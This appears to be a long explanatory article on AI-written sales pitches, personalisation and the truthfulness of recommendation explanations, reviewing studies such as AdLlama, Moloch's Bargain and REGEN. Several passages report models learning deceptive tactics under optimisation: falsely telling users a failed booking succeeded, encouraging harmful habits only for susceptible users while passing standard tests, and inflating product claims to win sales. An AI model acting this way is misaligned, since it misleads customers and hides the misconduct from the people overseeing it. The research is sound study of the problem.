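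In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week experiment in which it randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. Given the standard error, the relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

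This is good evidence that training on customers' responses can change what real people do. It isn't evidence about personalised endorsements, because AdLlama wrote for an ad's whole audience and had no information about individual readers. It was also rewarded for clicks rather than purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of whether the ads became more or less truthful. Advertisers on Facebook read each suggestion before using it, but a shop that writes a separate pitch for every customer could not check them all that way. The researchers name personalised emails and product descriptions as natural extensions of the method.

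*LLM-Auction* (2025) trained a model closer to a shop's assistant, one that answers queries and works advertisements into its replies. The training rewarded a high predicted click-through rate, and the clicks came from simulated users with 3,000 invented profiles. The reward penalised excessive advertising and formatting errors but not false claims, although the paper notes that a developer could add accuracy to the reward.

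### Selling to simulated customers

Simulated customers let researchers cheaply measure how accuracy changes as sales improve. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. They asked for a one-paragraph pitch that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Each customer had a short biography, sometimes that of a film character such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. All 20 customers read the same two pitches, so the pitches were not personalised.

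The researchers trained the models in two ways. The first method used only the pitch that most customers preferred, and the second also taught the model to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. They then tested the trained models against the originals on another 1,024 products and had GPT-4o check each pitch for misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Share of choices won against the original | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
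|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a Garmin sports watch case made no claim about the material. After training on winning pitches, the model mentioned "high-quality materials". After training with comments, it described soft, flexible silicone, which is not in the product description.

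The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with one method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and 5.9 points with another, which raised it by 14.0%. The 14.0% rise was small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. In two of El and Zou's three runs of the GPT-4o check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

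The second set of experiments gives firmer evidence of a trade-off between sales and accuracy. The simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of biographies, and Llama trained with comments won 57.1% of choices. Its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, increasing in all three runs. Qwen's results fit a trade-off less well. With the original customers, training on winning pitches raised its misrepresentation rate by more than half but won almost no extra sales, so the false claims evidently did not decide these customers' choices. The experiments do show that an instruction to be truthful did not reliably prevent false claims from becoming more common.

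El and Zou also asked 38 people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. But El and Zou did not test whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular, and the participants didn't spend any money.

"Sales" also has a narrow meaning here. Real shoppers can leave without buying anything, but the prompt told the simulated customers that they would buy one of the two products. A better pitch therefore got a larger share of a fixed number of purchases.

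Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of whom 793 paid. Chen gave a language model the start of each conversation and had it write the customer's next message. For customers who went on to buy, the simulated messages showed about the right level of interest. For those who did not, 13.5% of the simulated messages expressed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones. After a pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, and real customers 45%. Telling the model that it was free to lose interest hardly reduced the gap in accuracy between buyers and non-buyers.

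A seller trained on customers like these would overestimate how well pressure works. One remedy is to train the simulator on conversations with people, as in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026). In one of the paper's examples, the seller contacts a hesitant simulated customer again with a limited-time discount, a remark about other happy buyers and a warning about low stock. The customer asks it to stop, and the seller's score falls.

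Studies from 2026 suggest that competition can also encourage false claims without training the model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had information about its own limitations, while the client saw only the bids. After a round, the bidders rewrote their own instructions based on the result. When deception was permitted, Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and made more false claims. Even without permission to deceive, the models had made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. The researchers also guided bidders towards honesty, but honest strategies carried over less well to new tasks.

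*Toolflation* (2026) reports a similar result for product descriptions. Models acting as sellers rewrote the descriptions of real software tools, and other models chose which to buy. The sellers' only instruction was to compete, but with every model tested, the descriptions came to overstate what the tools could do. One model's descriptions became so inflated that buyers chose by position in the list. As in El and Zou's experiments, the text was the same for every reader.

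### A different text for susceptible users

When a model has information about the reader, training can teach it to mislead only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics, but none involved selling.

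In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed with an error that the user could not see. Users tended to disapprove when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers split the users into a susceptible group, who approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use, and others who approved of sensible advice. They gave the model a short description of each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the harmful habit with them and to advise everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility and the groups differed in some other way.

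The model learned this because no single style of reply earns approval from both groups. It gets the most reward by identifying the type of user and adapting to it, which is also what a shop wants from personalisation. Adapting in this way makes the problem hard to detect, because most conversations look fine. In standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

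Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, made little difference. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler tactics. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

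A purchase history contains much more information about a person than the short descriptions in this experiment. It could show, for example, that a customer often buys on impulse and rarely returns anything. If such customers respond well to exaggerated pitches, training a model to increase sales would likewise reward it for singling them out. It is unclear whether this would happen in a shop, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies and did not test purchase histories or real customers.

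### Rewarding accuracy as well

Developers can reply that none of this is inevitable, because they choose the reward and can include accuracy in it. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a scoring scheme for personalised answers that deducts three or four points for a factual error, such as recommending an item that doesn't exist. The scheme also penalises forcing in irrelevant personal details.

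P4LM's scores partly support the reply. The version trained only on appeal scored 0.52 on precision, and the one trained only on personalisation scored 0.47. With all four rewards, P4LM scored 0.71, not far below the 0.76 of the version trained only on precision, and it still beat PaLM2-L on appeal. By these measures, a pitch can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. But the human raters judged only the versions trained on a single reward, so nobody checked whether people would also find P4LM's pitches more accurate.

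The weights are also a problem because precision, which cannot exceed 1, has a weight of 2.0 and so can add at most two points to the total. Personalisation scores in the single-reward tests differed by more than ten points. If the rewards had the same scales in training as in the published results, the version trained only on personalisation would score 91.2 on P4LM's combined reward, compared with 86.8 for P4LM, despite being far less accurate.

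P4LM's pitch for *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* made a false claim about something the user cares about. The user's profile lists a dislike of predictable films, and the description P4LM received said that critics found the story clichéd. P4LM's pitch nevertheless described the film as "not predictable or formulaic". The pitch from the model that had only imitated example pitches included the criticism. Jeong and colleagues count P4LM's line as a success because it addresses the user's taste.

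An entailment score also depends on the source text. In PaLM2-L's description of *Terminator 2*, humans send a soldier back in time to protect the boy John Connor. In the film, the protector is a reprogrammed Terminator. P4LM repeated the mistake and named the soldier as Kyle Reese, a character from the first film. Jeong and colleagues present this pitch as an example of high precision. The imitation model described the protector correctly, but this could not help its score because the facts were not in the description. A shop that checks pitches against a seller's exaggerated product page would have the same problem.

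P4LM's precision reward covers only claims about the film, because the classifier does not receive the user's ratings. A product description cannot support a claim about the customer's past, whether the claim is true or invented. A shop would also need to check such claims against the purchase history. Neither check would show that the stated reason helped cause the recommendation.

A stricter design makes accuracy a condition instead of one item in a sum. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found that telling a model to sell led it to propose next steps more often, but also to make commitments it had no basis for. The paper suggests training a sales agent to maximise

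qualified progress − λ × misrepresentation of actions

where qualified progress means a referral, booking or lead that is suitable and authorised, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent must also keep product fit and support for its claims above fixed minimums, and harm to the consumer below a fixed maximum. If nothing suitable is in stock, it can decline to recommend anything. This is a proposal that the paper does not test.

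In the tent example, a minimum precision of 0.8 would rule out the less accurate pitch, whatever its other scores. The *Terminator 2* pitch could still have passed, because the text used to check it contained the same error.

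## Whether the stated reasons are true

Checking a pitch against the product description covers only part of it. The pitch also contains claims about the customer, and it gives a reason for connecting that customer with that product. Each part needs its own test:

- A product claim is true if it matches the product.
- A claim about the customer is true if it matches what the customer did, thought or wanted.
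- A stated reason is faithful if it helped to cause the recommendation.

For the tent pitch, someone can check the tent's size in the specification and the purchase of the boots in the order records, but neither source shows whether the boots influenced the shop's choice of the tent. Checking that requires examining the recommender system or running it again with a different history.

### True facts and a false reason

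When a separate language model writes the pitch, it has no access to the calculation behind the ranking. It has to find its own link between the product and the customer, and almost any customer's history contains one. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) calls the result a "faithfulness gap", in which an explanation written after the choice is plausible but mainly a rationalisation.

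The tent pitch would be unfaithful in this way if the shop were promoting the tent to everybody because it had too many in stock. The tent is large and warm, and the customer did buy the boots, but the shop would have shown them the tent whatever they had bought.

One way to test a reason is to remove the purchase it mentions and run the recommender again. In the earlier example, the two-number embeddings were (0.9, 0.2) for the customer, (0.8, 0.1) for the tent and (0.1, 0.9) for an evening bag. These numbers and the other customer numbers below are invented.

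| History used | Customer's numbers | Tent's score | Evening bag's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.740 | 0.270 |
| Without the boots | (0.85, 0.25) | 0.705 | 0.310 |
| Without any outdoor purchase | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.230 | 0.650 |

The boots raised the tent's score by 0.035, but the tent would have ranked first without them. Removing all the outdoor purchases puts the evening bag first. "You often buy outdoor gear" therefore explains this recommendation better than "you bought hiking boots", although both are true of the customer. A language model given only the purchase history cannot identify which purchases mattered, and will tend to cite the one that makes the best sentence.

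### Two pitches, claim by claim

Sayana and colleagues printed several of the pitches that Gemini wrote for REGEN. In two cases, the buyer later complained about the feature that the pitch had praised. One pitch praised the "spacious interior" of a Michael Kors tote bag, but the buyer found the bag smaller than expected. The other praised the comfort of Saucony running shoes, but the buyer found them uncomfortable at the sides and had to replace the insole.

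Gemini had not seen these complaints when it wrote the pitches. The evidence for them is second-hand, since the paper includes Gemini's account of the reviews but not the reviews themselves or the two product listings.

In the table, "supported" means Gemini's account backs the claim. "Unsupported" means nothing in the account backs it, though a listing or a fuller record might. "Contradicted" means the evidence goes against the claim, and "untestable" means no fact available at the time of sale could settle it.

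| Product | Claim | Type | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tote bag | Spacious interior | Product | Contradicted | The buyer found it smaller than expected |
| Tote bag | Multiple pockets | Product | Supported | The buyer mentioned them |
| Tote bag | Durable leather, adjustable handles | Product | Unsupported | The account mentions neither |
| Tote bag | Reliable "for years to come" | Product | Untestable | It is a prediction |
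| Tote bag | Customer bought clothing and sandals | Customer | Supported | The history includes sandals, dresses and underwear |
| Tote bag | Customer has a taste for "elegant accents" | Customer | Unsupported | Gemini inferred it from the purchases |
| Tote bag | It suits the customer "based on your previous purchases" | Stated reason | Contradicted as a cause | The researchers supplied the bag |
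| Running shoes | Comfortable and supportive fit | Product | Contradicted | The buyer replaced the insole |
| Running shoes | Everun landing zone, ISOFIT system | Product | Unsupported | Only the listing could confirm them |
| Running shoes | "Maximum comfort and energy return" | Product | Untestable | There is no measure or comparison |
| Running shoes | Customer has bought things for others | Customer | Supported | The customer bought socks for a friend |
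| Running shoes | Customer has valued comfort | Customer | Supported | A review of lingerie expressed this preference |
| Running shoes | Customer has enjoyed durable items | Customer | Unsupported | The account mentions comfort and fit only |
| Running shoes | Customer will like them because of past purchases | Stated reason | Contradicted as a cause | The researchers supplied the shoes |

Only four of the fourteen claims have support, and three of those are facts about the customer that they already knew. The claims about size and fit, which might have helped with the decision, turned out to be wrong for these buyers. One buyer's sore feet contradict the pitch, which promised comfort to that person in particular, though they don't prove that the shoe is uncomfortable in general. A shop could reduce the risk by giving the model other buyers' reviews of the same product, which might already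 mention that the bag is small or the insole is narrow.

Both stated reasons are false because no recommender system chose these products. The researchers took the last item each customer had bought and asked Gemini to write a pitch for it, so the sandals cannot be why the bag was recommended. In a real shop, the same sentence might be true, but it would look no different to the customer.

The shoe pitch also left out the most relevant fact about the customer, which was that they already knew the brand. The replacement insole came from their old Saucony shoes. Gemini had this information only from the review, which was written after the sale. The pitch instead mentioned items bought "for yourself and others", which is true of most online shoppers.

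### Motives inferred after the purchase

Gemini could read the customer's review of the latest product when it wrote the purchase reasons, but not when it wrote the pitches. The reasons are inferences worded as statements of motive, and the customers had not confirmed them. For the tote bag, Gemini wrote that the customer wanted a "stylish, relatively small tote bag". The only detail about size in Gemini's own account is that the bag was smaller than expected, so Gemini appears to have presented something that disappointed the customer as something the customer wanted.

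Sayana and colleagues foresaw this problem and instructed Gemini to leave out anything the customer learned after the purchase. Their auto-rater also gave each purchase reason a "foresight" score from 1 to 7, based on how much of the reason's information came from the review of that same product. A high score is a warning that the reason relies on something nobody could have known before the sale.

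Scores were mostly between 1 and 4 for office products but clustered at 4 and above for clothing. The researchers explain that office purchases are routine and follow from earlier ones, while clothing purchases depend more on the current item. That may be right, but it also means that the history alone often failed to explain why someone bought a dress, and Gemini filled the gap from the review. A shop could not write such a reason in advance, because the review is written after the purchase.

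A model trained on these texts can also invent parts of a customer's history. Sayana and colleagues trained a small Google model, PaLM 2 XXS, to explain purchases using embeddings of the customer's history. One customer had bought a rubber band ball, given it five stars and ordered another. The model's explanation referred instead to a "Ball Ornament Peanuts" and to a remark about a "service bag", neither of which appears in Gemini's version. The researchers marked the ornament as a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. A customer would probably notice an error like this in a pitch, but an invented motive is harder to reject because people are not always sure why they bought something.

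### When a summary changes a review

Language models can also distort reviews they are given. Product claims in a pitch may come from summaries of other buyers' reviews, and a sentence such as "you've praised the quality of your boots" summarises the customer's own. Researchers at the University of California San Diego measured this distortion in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). They had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative.

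The sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over both kinds of text. The university's press release gives the figure as 26.5%. The rates for each model appear in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and in Alessa and colleagues' replies to peer reviewers.

| Model | Sentiment changed, Amazon reviews | Sentiment changed, interviews |
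|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% |

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a current one may do better. But the two models from 2025, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, changed the sentiment more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, so age alone does not explain the differences. Some of the recorded changes may also be classifier errors. In a separate check, the classifier agreed with customers' star ratings for 92% of the 500 reviews.

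Some of the changes made the product look worse. For the four models with a published breakdown, the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of their summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

Alessa and colleagues used only summaries of that last kind in their experiment on buying, and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* confirms that the researchers picked examples with extreme changes. The 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and in 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

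The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to purchase, but the difference is 32 percentage points, from 52% to 84%, which is a relative increase of about 62%. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, participants were choosing between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, the 52% is close to an even split and doesn't mean that half of them wanted something with a bad review.

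The experiment is good evidence that reversing a review's verdict changes what people say they would buy. It does not show that AI summaries in general raise sales by anything close to 32 points. One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summarisers for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would distort the reviews less. Alessa and colleagues replied that shops use language models at a scale that makes human summaries infeasible, so the useful question is whether the models' errors are acceptable.

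When the researchers told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment, its rate of sentiment changes on Amazon reviews rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%. The best method they tried on this model lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

On a live website, the changes may lean more towards praise. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 US hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, and the gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Quan and Shen argue that this could meet the US legal standard for deception. Their scoring tool, VADER, adds up the emotional value of individual words and compresses the total to fit the scale, so a summary with many approving adjectives scores close to +1 even if it is fair. The size of the gap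 is therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that the gap varies across hotels because the summaries soften bad reviews.

### Promoting a product or helping someone judge it

Researchers on recommender systems recognised long before language models that an explanation can promote an item without helping the person judge it. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, called these two aims promotion and satisfaction, and designed an experiment to separate them. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation for it, then again after examining the book's details. The explanation has oversold the book if the first rating is higher than the second, and has helped the person judge it if the two are close.

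A chart of the book's ratings from similar readers, which earlier research had found persuasive, tended to make people overestimate the book. Bilgic and Mooney's own two styles of explanation gave people a more accurate idea of it. One listed keywords from the book's description that matched the reader's tastes, and the other listed the reader's past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. To find those ratings, the system removed each one in turn and measured how much the recommended book's score changed, which is the same test as removing the boots from the tent buyer's history.

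Tintarev and Masthoff's surveys extended the distinction to seven aims for an explanation: transparency, scrutability, trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Scrutability means letting users tell the system that it is wrong. Effectiveness means helping people make good decisions, while persuasiveness means convincing them to try or buy. None of the scores in Sayana and colleagues' auto-rater measured effectiveness. Measuring it would have required something like Bilgic and Mooney's second rating. The reviews of the tote bag and the shoes are informal examples of such a rating.

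An explanation may persuade even when it contains no information. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) at a university photocopier in New York. An experimenter with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use the machine. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60% agreed. That rose to 94% with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% with "because I have to make copies", which added nothing to the request.

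The shoe pitch comes close to this. It follows "You've previously purchased items for yourself and others" with "so you'll appreciate" the shoe, although buying socks for a friend has no bearing on running shoes. REGEN's pitch for a casual dress similarly mentions that the customer has bought "a variety of clothing items".

The photocopier result only weakly supports the idea that such lines sell things. The groups that heard the small request, to copy five pages, had only about 15 people each. When the experimenter asked to copy 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect. 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none at all, while 42% agreed when they heard the real one. People seem to have listened more carefully when agreeing meant a longer wait. Buying running shoes is a bigger decision than accepting a short wait, so an empty reason may do little there, though a cheap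 impulse purchase might be closer to the five-page request. The experiment also concerned a favour to a stranger standing nearby, and an empty reason in a shop's text could just as well annoy the reader.

### Measuring consistency and faithfulness

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to measure the truth of generated explanations on a large scale, but they use different standards. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, compared explanations with what customers went on to write. They used a language model to split Amazon reviews into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and did the same with explanations generated by six systems. Precision is the share of an explanation's statements that the review supports:

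precision = supported statements / all statements in the explanation

An explanation with four statements, one of which appears in the review, has a precision of 25%. Across five product categories, average precision ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%. The same explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. An explanation can evidently get a high BERTScore while making different claims from the right one. REGEN's similarity scores have the same weakness.

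These precision figures measure whether the customer's review supports a statement, not whether the statement is true of the product. If an explanation correctly describes a sweater as machine washable but the review only discusses its design, the statement counts as unsupported. *FIRE* (2025) criticises the practice of treating reviews as the correct explanation, and argues that an explanation should link the recommender's evidence to its output. By that standard, the tone should also match the predicted rating, so a product that the system expects the customer to find mediocre should not get an enthusiastic text.

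The systems that Kabongo and Guigue tested were also old. XRec, the only one built on a large language model, used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023. Their results still show that a system's ranking can depend heavily on the checker. For toys, XRec ranked second of the six systems on precision when a language model judged the statements, and fifth when an entailment classifier did.

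An explanation can also be accurate about the product but wrong about the customer's tastes. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, describe someone who likes warm, light-hearted films and is recommended a prison drama with themes of hope. The explanation accurately praises the film's realistic depiction of suffering, but this viewer avoids films about suffering. Their system, PURE, looks for connections between the customer's history and the product, discards those that are generic or don't fit the customer's tastes, and passes the rest to the language model. In tests on three datasets, it reduced both factual errors and explanations that conflicted with the customer's tastes.

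Wang and Liu conclude that faithfulness should include agreement with the user's preferences. This definition combines matching the user's preferences with giving the actual reason for a recommendation, and an explanation can do one without the other. If the shop showed the prison drama because it was popular, an explanation about hope and redemption would suit the viewer better than one about suffering, but it would be no closer to the actual cause. Choosing the reason that best suits the viewer could even make an unfaithful explanation harder to spot.

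*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) distinguishes model-side faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model made its prediction, from user-side faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with the reasons consumers themselves report. The researchers trained their system, RecPIE, to write explanations that improve its predictions, so the explanation contributes to the recommendation. They report that RecPIE did about as well as other methods or better on both kinds of faithfulness. This design is more promising than writing the reason afterwards, provided that the ranking depends on the text. The removal test can check this too, because if changing the explanation leaves the recommendation the same, the explanation was not a cause.

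Readers are unlikely to catch the failures. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a film recommender that records the path behind each choice, for example from a film the user watched, through a shared genre, to the recommended film. They had a language model write explanations under 18 conditions. In some, the model received the path. In others it received only the film's title, so it had to guess why the film was recommended to that user.

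In a study by Wardatzky and colleagues, 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations on qualities including transparency and persuasiveness. The models' rankings agreed moderately well with people's, but their absolute scores did not. Neither group reliably detected explanations with false content, and the researchers recommend auditing factual accuracy separately. A high transparency rating therefore shows only that an explanation seems to reveal how the system works.

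### A reason the customer can check

A shop could make much of this easier by attaching its evidence to the text. REGEN's pitch for a Columbia fishing shirt shows how little this would take. Gemini supported the pitch with the customer's steel-toe work boots, as proof of a liking for comfortable, high-quality clothing. Yet according to Gemini's own account, the customer had already bought a similar fishing shirt and given it five stars for its fit, quality and features. A checkable version might read:

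> You gave a similar fishing shirt five stars (see your review). This one is also made of quick-drying nylon (see the specification). We ranked this one first mainly because of your earlier shirt (leave that shirt out and see what changes).

The link to the review lets the customer compare the shop's paraphrase with their own words and notice if it omits a complaint. They can also explain that the shirt was a present. The link to the specification supports the product claim, but only as far as the manufacturer's description is accurate. The last link runs the removal test for the customer. It is the only link that tests faithfulness, and it requires the shop to record what influenced the ranking and pass that record to the writer.

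Faithful reasons would sometimes make poor advertising. If the removal test shows that the customer's history made no difference, the accurate reason to give is "this is one of our bestsellers", and the pitch is no longer personal.

An evaluator model that checks each pitch before a customer sees it can catch some false reasons. With the product listing, it can flag an invented material or a wrong pen width. With the full purchase history, it can flag a mention of a purchase the customer never made, or praise for something the customer disliked. If it also has other buyers' reviews, it can check a claim such as "spacious interior" against them. It cannot detect an error that is also in the listing, or determine whether the customer or someone else used a past purchase.

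No evaluator, however capable, can tell from the text, the listing and the customer's history whether a pitch gives the real reason for a recommendation. Suppose one shop ranks a tent first because of a customer's outdoor purchases, and another ranks it first because the warehouse is full. Both could send the same customer an identical pitch. The evaluator would have the same evidence in both cases and would have to give both pitches the same score, although only one gives the real reason. To tell them apart, it would need the ranking system's records or permission to run the ranking again.

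## How much personalisation adds to persuasion

Giving a reason for a recommendation can help sell a product, whether or not that reason is the real one. How much it helps is hard to measure because a shop that personalises a pitch often changes the product, wording and format at the same time. Many of the experiments cited on this subject also measure something else, such as whether a language model writes better ads than a person.

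### What a fair test looks like

To measure the effect of tailoring the message alone, a shop would choose a product for each customer and have one model write two texts about it, with the same length and instructions. The model would receive the customer's purchase history for only one of the texts. The shop would then show each customer one text at random and count purchases.

The product has to stay the same because a better choice of product can raise sales by itself. Suppose a shop sends messages to four groups of 1,000 customers, with these invented results:

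| Purchases per 1,000 customers | Generic text | Personalised text |
|---|---|---|
| Same bestseller for everyone | 20 | 21 |
| Product chosen for each customer | 30 | 31 |

Sales rise from 20 in the top-left group to 31 in the bottom-right group, or 55%. Item matching produces ten of the eleven extra sales, since the chosen products sell 30 with a generic text, and message tailoring produces one. A shop that had only those two groups might credit the writing for the whole increase.

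An effect of one sale in a thousand is also very hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the purchase rate and d is the difference the experiment should be able to find. To distinguish 3.0% from 3.1%, a shop would need about 466,000 customers in each group. Amazon could do that, but university researchers rarely can, so they usually measure clicks, ratings or what people say they would pay.

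The measured effect of personalisation also depends on the comparison text. Many studies compare an ad that matches the reader's personality with one written for the opposite personality. Suppose extraverts rate an ad for extraverts at 5, an ad for introverts at 4 and a plain ad at 5. The matching ad beats the mismatched one by a point, but the shop gains nothing by using it instead of the plain ad.

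### Experiments with product ads

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, ran the experiment closest to a real shop's pitch, a field test on WhatsApp. They worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products and randomly divided 21,328 of its customers into three groups. One group received a generated video in which a digital double of the brand's ambassador spoke to the customer about something related to their purchase history. Another received a personalised image with text, and the third received a video with the same brand message for everyone.

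Personalised video ads had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points higher than personalised image ads and 6.5 points higher than generic video ads, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). The generic videos therefore outperformed the personalised images by 2.9 points, so the video format evidently accounted for much of the difference in click-through rates.

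The 6.5-point difference between the two kinds of video is the better estimate of what personalisation added, but it does not isolate the effect of tailoring the message. A customer who had bought dishwashing liquid heard her name, then "I hope you're enjoying chemical-free and eco-friendly living", then a question about the retailer's new cleaning sheets. The generic video carried a brand message instead. The videos therefore differed in the product they promoted, the greeting and the reference to the customer's habits, and any of these could have produced the extra clicks.

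The retailer's marketing team also controlled what the videos said, so the experiment tested generated video more than generated wording. Each customer received only one ad, and talking videos that address customers by name may lose their appeal with repetition. Zaino reports in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* that the researchers also raise the question of novelty. She gives the gains as 9.4% and 6.5%, but they are percentage points.

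Advertisers may find personalised videos worthwhile even without a large effect. Kapoor and Kumar estimate that each video would cost roughly $13 in a run of 10,000, against about $120 if a celebrity recorded each one. The calculation is rough and leaves out the cost of handling the data. It matters less for text, because a model can write text for almost nothing with or without a purchase history.

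Experiments more often tailor messages to personality than to purchases. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, write two one-line ads for an invented phone, one for people high in openness, a trait linked to curiosity and new ideas, and one for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. They showed these to 400 people alongside two human-written ads for the same traits. Participants chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time and the human-written ads 48.9% of the time.

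This near-tie is evidence about who can write a personality-based ad, but not about whether such an ad beats a generic one, because all four ads were tailored. The researchers also compared readers who matched an ad with readers who did not. On a five-point scale, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 after reading the model's openness ad, against 3.69 for other readers. For the neuroticism ad, matching readers gave lower ratings than other readers, 3.77 against 4.15, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The two openness scores come from different people reading the same ad, so the gap may instead exist because people who like new things are keener on new phones.

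In a second experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues used general selling techniques instead of tailoring ads to personality. Newer models, including GPT-5, wrote the text, and an image generator supplied the pictures. People chose these ads over human-made ones 59.1% of the time. The ads did best when they appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or the product's popularity (62.5%), and had almost no advantage when they claimed scarcity (51.5%). The pictures accounted for part of the overall advantage, and the models had changed, so the results don't establish that general techniques work better than tailoring to personality. But the ads did well without any information about the reader, so a shop's generic text can compete strongly with its personalised text.

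#### A live test on Facebook's parent platforms

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a 2026 conference paper by El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, reports a field test of personalised ads. The researchers had three language models write ads for a travel article and ran the best ones on Meta's platforms in the UK. Each campaign targeted one group (women, men, people aged 18 to 24, or people aged 55 and over) with five versions of the ad. One had only an image, one added a generic text, and three added a text written for that group. The personalised texts adapted the tone, introduced themes the model associated with the group, or picked out details of the article that might appeal to the group.

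The table gives the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved or commented on each version.

| Group | Image only | Generic text | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

None of the three kinds of personalisation produced a significant overall gain, meaning one too large to put down to chance. Women responded more to the personalised texts than to the generic one, but just as much to a picture with no text. Among older adults, adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing, while older adults most often chose the one with added themes.

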